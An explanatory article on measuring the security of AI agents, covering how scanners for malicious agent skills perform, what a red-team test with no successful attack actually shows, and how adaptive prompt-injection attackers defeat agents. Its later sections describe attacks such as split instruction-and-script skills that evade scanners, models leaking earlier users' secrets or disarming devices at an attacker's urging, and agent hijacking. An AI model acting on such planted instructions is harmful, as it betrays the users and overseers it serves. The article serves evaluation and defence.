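Cisco's scanner caught more malicious skills than the pipeline did, but a pass from the pipeline is slightly better evidence that a skill is safe, because harmless skills rarely fail the pipeline. In the marketplace of 10,000 skills, the pipeline would pass 8,783, of which 75 (0.9%) would be malicious. Cisco's scanner would pass 4,319, of which 44 (1.0%) would be malicious. Someone who wants twenty skills would run slightly less risk choosing from those that passed the pipeline. A marketplace operator who worries about the total number of malicious skills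 on offer might still choose Cisco's scanner.

Even a 1.0% chance that a passed skill is malicious adds up when software installs many skills automatically. If each of 100 passed skills has a 1.01% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.9899¹⁰⁰, or about 64%. Without any scan it would be over 99%. To get it below 5% from the same starting point, the scanner would have to pass malicious skills only about 0.01 times as often as harmless ones. Even if it never refused a harmless skill, it could miss no more than one malicious skill in a hundred. The calculation treats the 100 skills as independent. Malicious skills often arrive in batches from one publisher, so malicious installations may be more clustered, but the expected number is still about one. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the skills can access.

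### The same scanner under another rule

These ratios apply to a scanner combined with a rule for turning its alerts into a verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues treated a single alert from the default Cisco scanner as a flag, but required six from OSS-Detect-Backdoor and eleven from YARA. For Cisco's version with a language model, they used the tool's own "safe" or "unsafe" result. They chose the thresholds on a separate set of 560 skills and kept them fixed, because tuning them on the test skills would have made the scanners look more accurate than they are. The default Cisco threshold leaves little room for adjustment, because the median number of alerts was one for both malicious and harmless skills. Requiring two alerts would have passed at least half of the malicious skills.

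Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, tested Cisco's scanner under a stricter rule that counted only alerts rated high or critical. On 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills, it flagged 2.5% of the malicious ones and 1.1% of the harmless ones. The ratio is 0.99, so a clean scan lowers a 5% chance that a skill is malicious to 4.9%. The scanner was also given only each skill's main instruction text, not its scripts, and the test skills came from other collections. The two results therefore do not contradict each other, but a buyer who knows only that "Cisco's scanner found nothing" cannot tell whether to use a ratio of 0.19 or 0.99.

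In the same test, a scanner called SkillFortify flagged 25.3% of the malicious skills and 49.9% of the harmless ones. Malicious skills were therefore 1.49 times as likely to pass as harmless ones, so a pass would raise a 5% chance that a skill is malicious to 7.3%. A gate that relied on this verdict would do more harm than one that ignored it, at least for skills like those in the test.

The choice of test set can change a scanner's measured sensitivity just as much. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines 703 malicious skills collected from public registries and sharing sites with 3,214 generated ones, which were kept only if their malicious behaviour occurred when an agent ran them in a sandbox (an isolated test machine). VirusTotal's measured sensitivity varied by 66 percentage points depending on which skills were included. It ranked near the top of the tested scanners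 on the collected skills alone, but near the bottom on the full set. Two accounts had published 81% of the collected skills, most of them part of one cryptocurrency-theft campaign. The higher figure is therefore a fair guide to whether VirusTotal would detect another copy of that campaign, but a poor guide to whether it would detect a new attack.

Detection also varies widely by kind of attack, which an average doesn't show. The best scanner that Guo and colleagues tested caught 98.4% of the skills containing malicious code, but did far worse on attacks in the written instructions. A pass from it is strong evidence against malicious code but weak evidence against malicious instructions. Attackers who rewrite a skill until it passes, or who hide instructions in an image, would lower the scanner's sensitivity further.

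Vendors' own figures need the same care. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a Snyk report, claims that the company's critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. But the confirmed malicious skills were ones these detectors had flagged and a person had then checked. A skill that every detector missed could not have entered the test, so the figure is little help in estimating how many such skills exist. The report does warn that its result holds only for this hand-picked set.

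Only 7 malicious skills got past Cisco's scanner in the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, so the estimate is imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.09 to 0.42, which puts the chance that a skill is malicious after a pass between 0.5% and 2.1%. For OSS-Detect-Backdoor the interval is 0.76 to 1.17, so a pass from it may carry no information. Two-thirds of the harmless skills in the collection came from a curated list that nobody on the team had checked for malice. If some of them were malicious, a few of the alarms counted as false were correct. The team removed exact duplicates but not near-copies, and the collection included no skills written to evade these particular tools.

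### How common malicious skills are

The calculation also needs the prior, which is the chance that a component is malicious before the scan. The 5% used so far has some support. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a survey of two marketplaces, is the nearest match. It judged 338 listings, 5.4% of those it examined, to be malicious or suspicious, and about 3.3% to be outright malicious. It compares the 5.4% with an earlier scan of 31,132 skills that put likely malicious intent at roughly one in twenty.

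Other counts differ widely. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. A flagged skill is not necessarily malicious, and a scanner with many false alarms would flag a high share of skills even in a marketplace with no malicious ones. If 46.8% were used as the prior, the probability that a skill is malicious would still be about 15% after it passed Cisco's scanner.

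Holzbauer and colleagues suspected false alarms, so they examined the software project around each flagged skill. A skill that runs commands on a server, for example, looks less suspicious in a project for managing servers. They report that 15 of 2,887 pairings of a skill with its project, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. This is not a percentage of all skills, because the team drew the pairings at random from those that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged. They also excluded ClawHub, where investigators have found much of the known malware, because its skills have no surrounding GitHub project to examine.

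The 0.52% may understate the share of malicious skills among those that two scanners had flagged, so it doesn't establish that the share among all skills on those sites is even lower. The check counted a pairing as suspicious only if the project itself looked suspicious, so it would have cleared a malicious skill inside a respectable-looking project. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build such a project. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them benign, which supports the view that most alarms are false, but the sample is too small to estimate how many of the rest are malicious.

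Confirmed cases give a lower limit on the share of skills that are malicious. The Snyk report found 76 malicious skills among 3,984 on ClawHub, or 1.9%, but its reviewers did not have time to check everything the detectors had flagged. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380, or 0.16%, but it ran only suspicious candidates in a sandbox, so malicious skills that looked innocent at the selection stage were not counted. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and found 82 that hid a malicious payload behind a legitimate-looking function, but it too looked for them only among the skills its scanner had picked out.

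The result depends more on the prior than on the choice between Cisco's scanner and the pipeline. Here the ratio is fixed at 0.19, and the last column again assumes independent installations.

| Estimate used as the prior | Before the scan | After a pass from Cisco's scanner | At least one malicious skill in 100 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed cases | 0.16% | 0.03% | 3% |
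| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, confirmed cases | 1.9% | 0.4% | 31% |
| *Beyond Maliciousness*, malicious or suspicious | 5.4% | 1.1% | 67% |
| Koi Security's audit of ClawHub in early 2026 | 12% | 2.6% | 93% |

Some of this spread reflects real differences, since the counts come from different marketplaces and months, and a single campaign can change the share substantially. Snyk found one party that had created more than 40 skills following the same pattern. The more relevant prior for a user is the share of malicious skills among those that people like them install, which may differ from the share among all listings. Popularity may not be a reliable way to narrow it down. The 100 most used skills on skills.sh set off no critical alerts, but Snyk saw malicious skills with high download counts and warns that publishers can inflate those counts. *Beyond Maliciousness* found opposite relationships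 between popularity and maliciousness in its two marketplaces.

It also matters whether the share of malicious components was measured before or after scanning. Suppose a marketplace scans every upload and removes what fails, and a researcher then finds that 1% of the remaining skills are malicious. That 1% already includes the effect of the scan, so multiplying it by the same scanner's ratio would count one pass twice. Malicious skills do get through. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that run or claim security checks, including ClawHub and skills.sh.

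### ClawHub's scanners against human reviewers

Most scanner tests use skills already known to be malicious. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) instead had people review ordinary ClawHub listings and compared their judgements with the results from the marketplace's three scanners: one built on a language model, one that matches patterns in code and text, and VirusTotal.

The researchers started with 61,990 listings from June 2026 that had a usable result from all three scanners. They kept only those that matched an archived March copy file for file, so that the reviewers would examine the same files as the scanners. This left a pool of 276, from which they drew 180 cases, 80 flagged by at least one scanner and 100 flagged by none. Two reviewers with several years of experience labelled each case without seeing the scanner results and settled disagreements by discussion. In the end,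 they judged that 69 cases should be flagged and 111 should not. In the rates below, each case is weighted in proportion to the number of similar cases in the pool.

| Scanner | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False-positive rate | Share of flags that reviewers agreed with | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (53–70%) | 18.72% | 67.40% | 0.48 |
| Pattern matching | 21.67% (17–27%) | 4.62% | 74.84% | 0.82 |
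| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31%) | 15.46% | 50.74% | 0.89 |

The reviewers' "flag" means a definite concern that a person should look at, for instance about privacy or money. A careless author can earn one as easily as a hostile author, so although about 39% of the pool deserved a flag, that figure is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The low figure for VirusTotal is also partly unfair to it, since it looks mainly for known malware. The table is still the right one for a gate that treats a pass as a reason to skip further review.

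The pool is itself biased because it contains only skills that were still listed in June and had not changed since March. It excludes any skill that ClawHub had removed as malicious by then, so the scanners' results don't include any detections of those skills. Xiong and Zhang limit their rates to the 276 cases for this kind of reason.

The three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446. The language model alone flagged 15,874. Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement among five tools on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one tool flagged 8,402 skills, and all five flagged 33. A gate that rejects any flagged skill would block nearly a third of those skills, while one that rejects only skills flagged by all five tools would block almost none.

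### Why three passes do not count three times

With this much disagreement it is tempting to treat the scanners as independent witnesses, and to multiply the odds by one ratio for each pass. The rule for two scanners, A and B, is

P(both pass | malicious) = P(A passes | malicious) × P(B passes | malicious and A passed).

Multiplying the two scanners' ratios replaces P(B passes | malicious, A passes) with P(B passes | malicious), which assumes that the malicious skills A passes are no more likely than other malicious skills to pass B. If both scanners miss anything that is absent from the package or happens only when the skill runs, B will also miss the malicious skills that A missed. The ratio's denominator requires the same assumption for harmless skills.

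The ClawHub audit provides a check on the shortcut of multiplying the ratios. Here, 0.48, 0.82 and 0.89 multiply to 0.35, so three passes should lower the chance that a skill deserved a flag from the pool's 39% to about 18%. The reviewers flagged 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. By the same calculation, a pass from the language model alone leaves about a 23% chance. The difference between 23% and 24% is well within the error of a sample this size, so the audit shows no detectable benefit from the other two scanners' passes. The three scanners together missed about 35% of the skills that deserved a flag, compared with the 23% they would have missed if their misses had been independent.

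Two scanners that flag few of the same skills can therefore still miss the same malicious ones, because the flags they don't share may be false alarms about harmless skills. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that makes this likely. The instructions tell the agent to save a file, and a script in the package later loads it. The script looks ordinary to a tool that reads code, and the instruction looks ordinary to a tool that reads text, but together they cause harm. Guo and colleagues also found that combining code scanners with defences against planted instructions did not close this gap.

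Requiring a component to pass more scanners can even leave a user worse off, with fewer components to choose from and a larger share of them malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Rivera and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA (2026), reports scanner results for 67,453 skills along with ClawHub's final verdict on each. ClawHub labelled 206 of them malicious, or 0.31%. Among the skills that VirusTotal did not flag, 56 of 62,228 were labelled malicious, or 0.09%. Among those that none of VirusTotal, pattern matching and NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged, the figure was 50 of 31,853, or 0.16%.

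The odd result comes from SkillSpector, which looks for skills with too much power or too little disclosure. It flagged nearly half of the marketplace but only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, so requiring its pass removes a much larger share of harmless skills than of malicious ones. Its warnings are poor evidence of malice, but they still matter when a user decides what a skill may do.

These figures overstate VirusTotal's accuracy. The language model that gave the final verdict, almost always GPT-5.5, had seen the scanners' results, so when the two agree, the verdict may just be repeating VirusTotal. The "malicious" label also covers more than attacks on the user. One skill received it for openly helping people get around websites' bot defences. Koc and colleagues warn readers not to treat the labels as the truth, and plan to have people review the disputed cases.

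The safe way to use several scanners is to treat them as a single test. This involves running all of them on skills already known to be malicious or harmless, measuring how often each group gets every required pass, and calculating one ratio from the two rates. This method doesn't assume that the scanners are independent of each other, but the labels have to come from another source.

Giving one system several kinds of evidence may work better than combining separate verdicts. Truong-Le and colleagues gave the same language-model system different material about each test skill. With only the skill's own content, it missed 26 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones, so malicious skills passed at half the rate of harmless ones, a ratio of 0.50. Adding pattern-matching results cut the false alarms to 3 but doubled the misses to 52, which raised the ratio to 0.68 and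 made a pass less informative. Replacing those results with a record of what happened when an agent tried the skill in a sandbox lowered the ratio to 0.23. With both kinds of evidence it was 0.16, so pattern matching appeared to help when the system also had the sandbox record.

That last improvement rests on five skills and a single run, so it could be luck. The gain from the sandbox is larger and has a plausible cause, because the record contains evidence that the other scanners never collect. But each skill got one attempt of at most five minutes, with dummy data and no real credentials. A skill that waits until the next day, or until it finds a real password, would leave nothing in the record.

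## What a test with no successful attack shows

When an auditor attacks an agent 300 times and every attempt fails, the measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate could still be about 1%. That 1% applies only to the kinds of attack the auditor tried, and an attacker may choose a different kind.

### The highest rate that fits a clean result

Let *p* be the true success rate. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 5%, 300 failures in a row would happen in only about one test in five million. If *p* were 0.1%, they would happen in 74% of tests, so a clean result is hardly evidence against a rate that low. By convention, statisticians reject the rates at which a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

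upper bound on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If all 300 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.99%, at 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for this limit in small medical trials and warn against calling a treatment harmless because a few patients had no side effects. If seven patients take a drug and none loses any hearing, the true rate of hearing loss could still be as high as 28%, even at the looser 90% confidence level.

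When *p* is small, the 95% bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. With ten attempts it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. For 99% confidence, an auditor replaces the 3 with 4.6, so 300 clean attempts give a bound of about 1.5%.

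The bound applies only if the auditor saw no successful attacks. If the audit passed any agent with fewer than 25 successful attacks in 500 attempts, an agent that failed 24 times also passed, and its true failure rate could be nearly 7%.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Over 500 attempts, that chance is about 99% if *p* is 1% and about 39% if *p* is 0.1%.

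| Clean attempts in the test | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 500 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Putting the bound into the formula for *k* attempts gives 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*), which is 95% when *k* equals *n*. So however long a clean test was, it cannot rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the auditor did has a 95% chance of getting in. For an agent that reads e-mail from strangers, 300 attempts is a small number, because one person with a script can send that many messages in an afternoon.

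An auditor needs about 300,000 attempts with no successful attack to support a success rate below 1 in 100,000. A tester who makes 100 attempts a day would need 3,000 working days, or more than eleven years. If one attempt succeeds, the auditor needs about 474,000 attempts in total.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, described the same difficulty in safety engineering. The target for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They considered an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This chance is one half when *t* = *t*₀, so an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing would require a billion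 hours of testing without a failure, about 114,000 years on one machine.

Repairing faults found during a test improves reliability less and less as the test continues. Littlewood and Strigini found in the failure records of one command-and-control system that almost twelve times as much testing had made the average time between failures only 3.6 times longer. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and those that remain are rare and slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. At the time, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow the assumption that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

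The calculation applies to ordinary use. An attacker looks for inputs that make a system fail, so the same number of hours without a failure is weaker evidence that the system can resist attack.

### What a prior adds

A 95% bound does not mean there is a 95% chance that the success rate for this particular agent is below it. Calculating that chance requires a prior, a judgement made before the test about how plausible each success rate is. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the rates that make 300 failures likely.

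A beta distribution, a common choice of prior, works as if *s* successful and *f* failed attempts had already been seen before the test. After *n* failed attempts in the test, the expected success rate is *s*/(*s* + *f* + *n*). If *s* = 1, the chance that at least one of the next *k* attempts succeeds is *k*/(*f* + *n* + *k*). The table applies this to 300 failed attempts followed by 500 attacks.

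| Belief before the test | Imagined attempts | Expected success rate afterwards | Chance of at least one success in 500 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 1 success in 2 | 0.33% | 62% |
| Similar agents give way once in 20 attempts | 1 success in 20 | 0.31% | 61% |
| Similar agents give way once in 1,000 attempts | 1 success in 1,000 | 0.08% | 28% |

The first two prior beliefs barely affect the result because 300 real attempts outweigh them. In the last row, the prior outweighs the test. That is reasonable if the auditor has attacked agents closely similar to this one about a thousand times. If the prior comes from the vendor's confidence in its own product, the 28% mostly reflects that confidence.

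*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior can change the estimated risk when no events have been observed. In its example, 167 patients receive a new dye for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8%. The old dye caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%. Priors intended to express ignorance also disagree, and those in common use give limits from 1.8% down to almost zero for the same data.

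When a reliability target is extreme, an observer's confidence after a test depends almost entirely on what they believed before it. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours but is tested for only a thousand. In one of their examples, an observer who is satisfied after the test must have started with a 46% belief that the system would last the million hours.

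Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-positive rate were at its upper bound, 3/13,000, the chance that she had the disorder would be 1.8%. With the average rate from a prior based on medical advice, the chance was 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious estimate made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, a security team that uses the upper bound on an alarm's false-positive rate could take a real alarm less seriously than it should.

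### When 300 attempts are worth less

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose a tester starts with ten attacks and has a language model reword each thirty times. If the agent's response depends only on the underlying attack, all thirty versions succeed or fail together. The test then contains ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

The outcomes of variants of the same attack are usually partly correlated. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With thirty variants and ρ = 0.5, 300 prompts count as about 19 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of roughly 14% on the success rate. The auditor can't measure ρ from a test with no successful attacks, because every outcome is the same,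 and has to estimate it from weaker agents, on which some attempts succeed. A report should therefore give the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of prompts.

The bound also holds only if the auditor draws attacks in the same proportions as real attackers. Littlewood and Strigini set the equivalent requirement for ordinary software tests, and add that nobody knows how to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another. Suppose 270 of the 300 attempts hid orders in the text of an e-mail and 30 hid them in an image. For an attacker who sends only images, only those 30 attempts count, and the bound is 9.5%. The bound from a static test also does not apply to adaptive attacks.

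The system must also stay the same. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists changes that can alter a product's behaviour without any change to its code, such as a new model version, a revised prompt template or new documents for the model to consult. Repairs made during the audit are changes too. If attempt 200 succeeds, and the next 300 attempts fail after the vendor fixes the weakness, the evidence for the repaired agent is 300 failed attempts, not 499. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that a long period of use without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

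A test counts only the successful attacks that its judge, a person or a program, recognises. If the judge notices only half of them, the upper bound on the true success rate doubles, so 300 attempts with no recorded success are consistent with a rate as high as 2%, rather than 1%. A judge that reads only the agent's final reply may miss an attack that made the agent forward a file without mentioning it. More attempts will not help if the judge can never see that kind of success.

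Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought that because faster computers make very long tests practical, a more important limit had become whether testers can trust the test equipment and the method of judging success. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

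Longer tests eventually stop helping because the test setup itself may be faulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that the success rate of attacks on an agent is equally likely to be 1% or practically zero, and that there is a 2% chance that a faulty setup records every attempt as a failure. After 300 attempts with no recorded success, there is a 6.4% chance that the true rate is 1%. That chance falls to 2.0% after 3,000 attempts and is still 2.0% after three million. Beyond 3,000 attempts, an auditor would learn more from planting a known weakness and checking that the setup detects it.

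### Estimating what the testers missed

When a test does find weaknesses, the pattern of findings can indicate how much remains. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, approximates the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of weakness. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of attempts. Suppose 200 attempts reveal five kinds of weakness, two of them repeatedly and three only once. The estimate is then 3/200, or 1.5%. This works because each attempt can be treated as the one that follows the other 199, and exactly three of the 200 found a kind that the others had not.

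*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds many generated inputs to other software to try to make it fail. The approach comes from ecologists, who estimate how many insect species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. If many species turn up only once in the sample, there are probably others that nobody has caught.

A clean security test has found no kind of weakness exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test finds a new kind is 0/*n*, or zero. Because it is zero however many tests were run, it can't be used to interpret a clean pass. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* still applies Good–Turing to fuzzing campaigns that find no vulnerabilities, by counting the parts of the program that each input reaches instead of bugs. If one run in a hundred still reaches code that no other run has reached, unexplored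 code probably remains, and it may contain a bug.

Lee and Böhme (2025) explain in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that dividing the number of program parts seen exactly once by the number of runs can greatly overstate the danger, because a single run may reach many new parts at once. In their imaginary program, the hundredth run enters a long, rarely used branch, and the number of parts seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. They instead count the runs that reached at least one such part. Three of the 100 runs did, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of the older method's.

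An auditor of agents could similarly record the sequence of tools the agent uses in each attempt. If 9 of 300 failed attacks produced a sequence seen in no other attempt, the chance of a new sequence next time is about 3%. This limits the chance of a successful attack only if success would involve a new sequence. An agent that regularly sends e-mail, for example, can leak a secret in an e-mail without using a new sequence. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies such estimates only to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the assessor's.

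Capture–recapture estimates the number of weaknesses instead of the chance of finding a new one. It needs two teams that test the same system separately. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the weaknesses, its 10 findings imply 30 in total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

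Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18, which leaves 12 unseen. With numbers this small, one match more or fewer changes the estimate a lot. Three shared findings would imply 40 weaknesses in total, and five would imply 24. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded findings describe the same weakness. If neither team finds anything, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0 and gives no estimate.

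The estimate is too low when the teams tend to find the same weaknesses. Suppose a system has 60 weaknesses, 20 of them easy and 40 hard, and each team finds half of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each team finds 12 on average, and about five are on both lists. The formula then gives 12 × 12 / 5.1, or about 28, less than half the true number. Nearly all the shared findings are easy weaknesses, so the estimate leaves out most of the hard ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect in programming. Even when teams work independently on the same task, their programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two red teams with the same training and the same library of attacks would share even more findings. If the teams instead divide the work, they share few findings and the estimate is too high.

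### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/*n* rule treats all failed attempts alike, although some may have come close to succeeding. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a prompt it refuses once may work on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, either by running the prompt many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Two prompts that both failed in an ordinary test may have chances of one in a million and one in fifty.

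The most dangerous prompt among 100,000 is usually worse than the most dangerous among 1,000. Let *p*ₙ be the chance of success that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that these chances often follow a straight line,

−log(−log *p*ₙ) = *c* + *d* log *n*,

where *c* and *d* are constants. They fit the line to the ten most successful prompts in a small test and extend it to larger numbers. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the tenth best has a chance of 10⁻⁴ and the best has 10⁻³ (the figures are invented). From one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 2.25 and then to 1.69. The best of 100,000 prompts would therefore succeed about 2% of the time. Yet a test that ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have been clean.

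Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on several Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. If the forecast is 0.1% and the true value is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 99%, not the 39% the forecast implies.

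Most of these checks used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers ran each prompt 100 times or more and looked for useful instructions anywhere in the answers. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

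The method still assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues excluded attackers who adapt, and they did not test agents that use tools. The line depends on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can shift it. Testing 300 attacks 100 times each would also take 30,000 runs, though Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on unpromising prompts. For an agent, each run might mean resetting a mailbox and a set of files. An audit report would also have to give each attack's result over all its runs, because the line can't be fitted from the total number of successes alone.

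## Attacks outside the tested categories

To allow for the kinds of attack that an auditor did not try, divide everything an agent will face into attacks that belong to tested categories and attacks that do not. Then

overall success rate = share in tested categories × success rate there + share outside × success rate outside.

Suppose 10% of attacks succeed in every category. The developer then strengthens the agent, and it passes an audit in which only 1% of attacks succeed, but the rate in the untested categories stays at 10%. If 70% of attacks fall in the tested categories, the overall rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. The untested categories contribute 3.0 of those 3.7 points, so even cutting the tested rate to zero would only lower the total to 3.0%. Extending the audit to half of the untested attacks, and reducing their success rate to 1% as well, would lower it to 2.35%.

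However, attackers can change the share of attacks that falls in each category. Someone who makes 20 attempts of each kind can expect two successes in an untested category and 0.2 in a tested one, and will probably continue with whatever worked, even without seeing the audit report. If attackers switch entirely to the untested categories, the overall rate returns to 10%. A reader who takes the audit's 1% as the overall rate would put the chance of at least one success in 20 attacks at 18%, but it is 53% at 3.7% and 88% at 10%.

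### How much one agent's results vary

Differences this large or larger occur in practice. For *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) wrote 21 scenarios in which one AI model attacks another that is doing an ordinary job, such as reviewing papers or helping with code. In each "battle" the attacker gets up to 15 attempts and sees the defender's reply to each before writing the next. The defender has no memory of earlier attempts. A program checks each reply against a fixed rule, and the battle ends at the first success. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five battles per scenario for each pairing, or 945 in all.

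Attackers won 7.9% of the battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The researchers reran three scenarios with 20 battles per pairing, or 60 per defender, to measure single scenarios more precisely. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| What the defender must not do | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal an earlier user's secret (coding assistant) | 30 of 60 (38–62%) | 6 of 60 (5–20%) | 3 of 60 (2–14%) |
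| Accept a paper because of a false claim of authority (reviewer) | 0 of 60 (0–6%) | 1 of 60 (0.3–9%) | 26 of 60 (32–56%) |
| Unlock or disarm a device at an attacker's suggestion (home assistant) | 0 of 60 (0–6%) | 4 of 60 (3–16%) | 1 of 60 (0.3–9%) |

An auditor who tested Opus only as a reviewer and a home assistant would have reported 120 battles without a loss. In the scenario that auditor left out, attackers won half the time. The intervals are far apart, so chance can't explain the gap. The researchers chose these scenarios after seeing the first results, so the gaps are probably wider than usual. But a large gap remained when they reran two of the scenarios in July with Opus as the only attacker. As defender, Opus lost 38 of 60 battles over the secret and none of 60 over the paper.

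Results also depend on which model attacks. In the paper-reviewing scenario, Gemini as defender lost 15 of 20 battles against Gemini, 11 of 20 against Opus, and none of 20 against GPT-5.4. An auditor who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have recorded no successful attacks in a category where Gemini as attacker won three-quarters of its battles.

Some of the zeros also depend on the scoring rule. In a scenario about confidential assessments of suppliers, Opus lost none of 15 battles under the main rule and 11 of 15 under a broader rule that searched the whole output for protected text. The broader rule can be too harsh because it counts replies that only repeat something the attacker had supplied. Jain and colleagues do not treat a zero under the main rule as an upper limit. Their defenders also had no real tools, so a successful attack means that the defender gave a forbidden answer,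 not that it took a real action.

### Static tests against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker can raise the success rate inside the tested categories too. If Jain and colleagues had counted only the first attempt in each battle, they would have found success rates of 0%, 0% and 1% against the three defenders. The extra attempts were only part of the reason for the rise. In a separate experiment, attackers with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when they could not.

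In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, found that an AI agent was far more vulnerable to new attacks than to known ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces where an agent does a task while reading material that an attacker has planted. The agent ran on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks comparatively well; the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks against this model using some of the tasks in one environment, and tried them on other tasks that they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other environments, although they were not designed for them.

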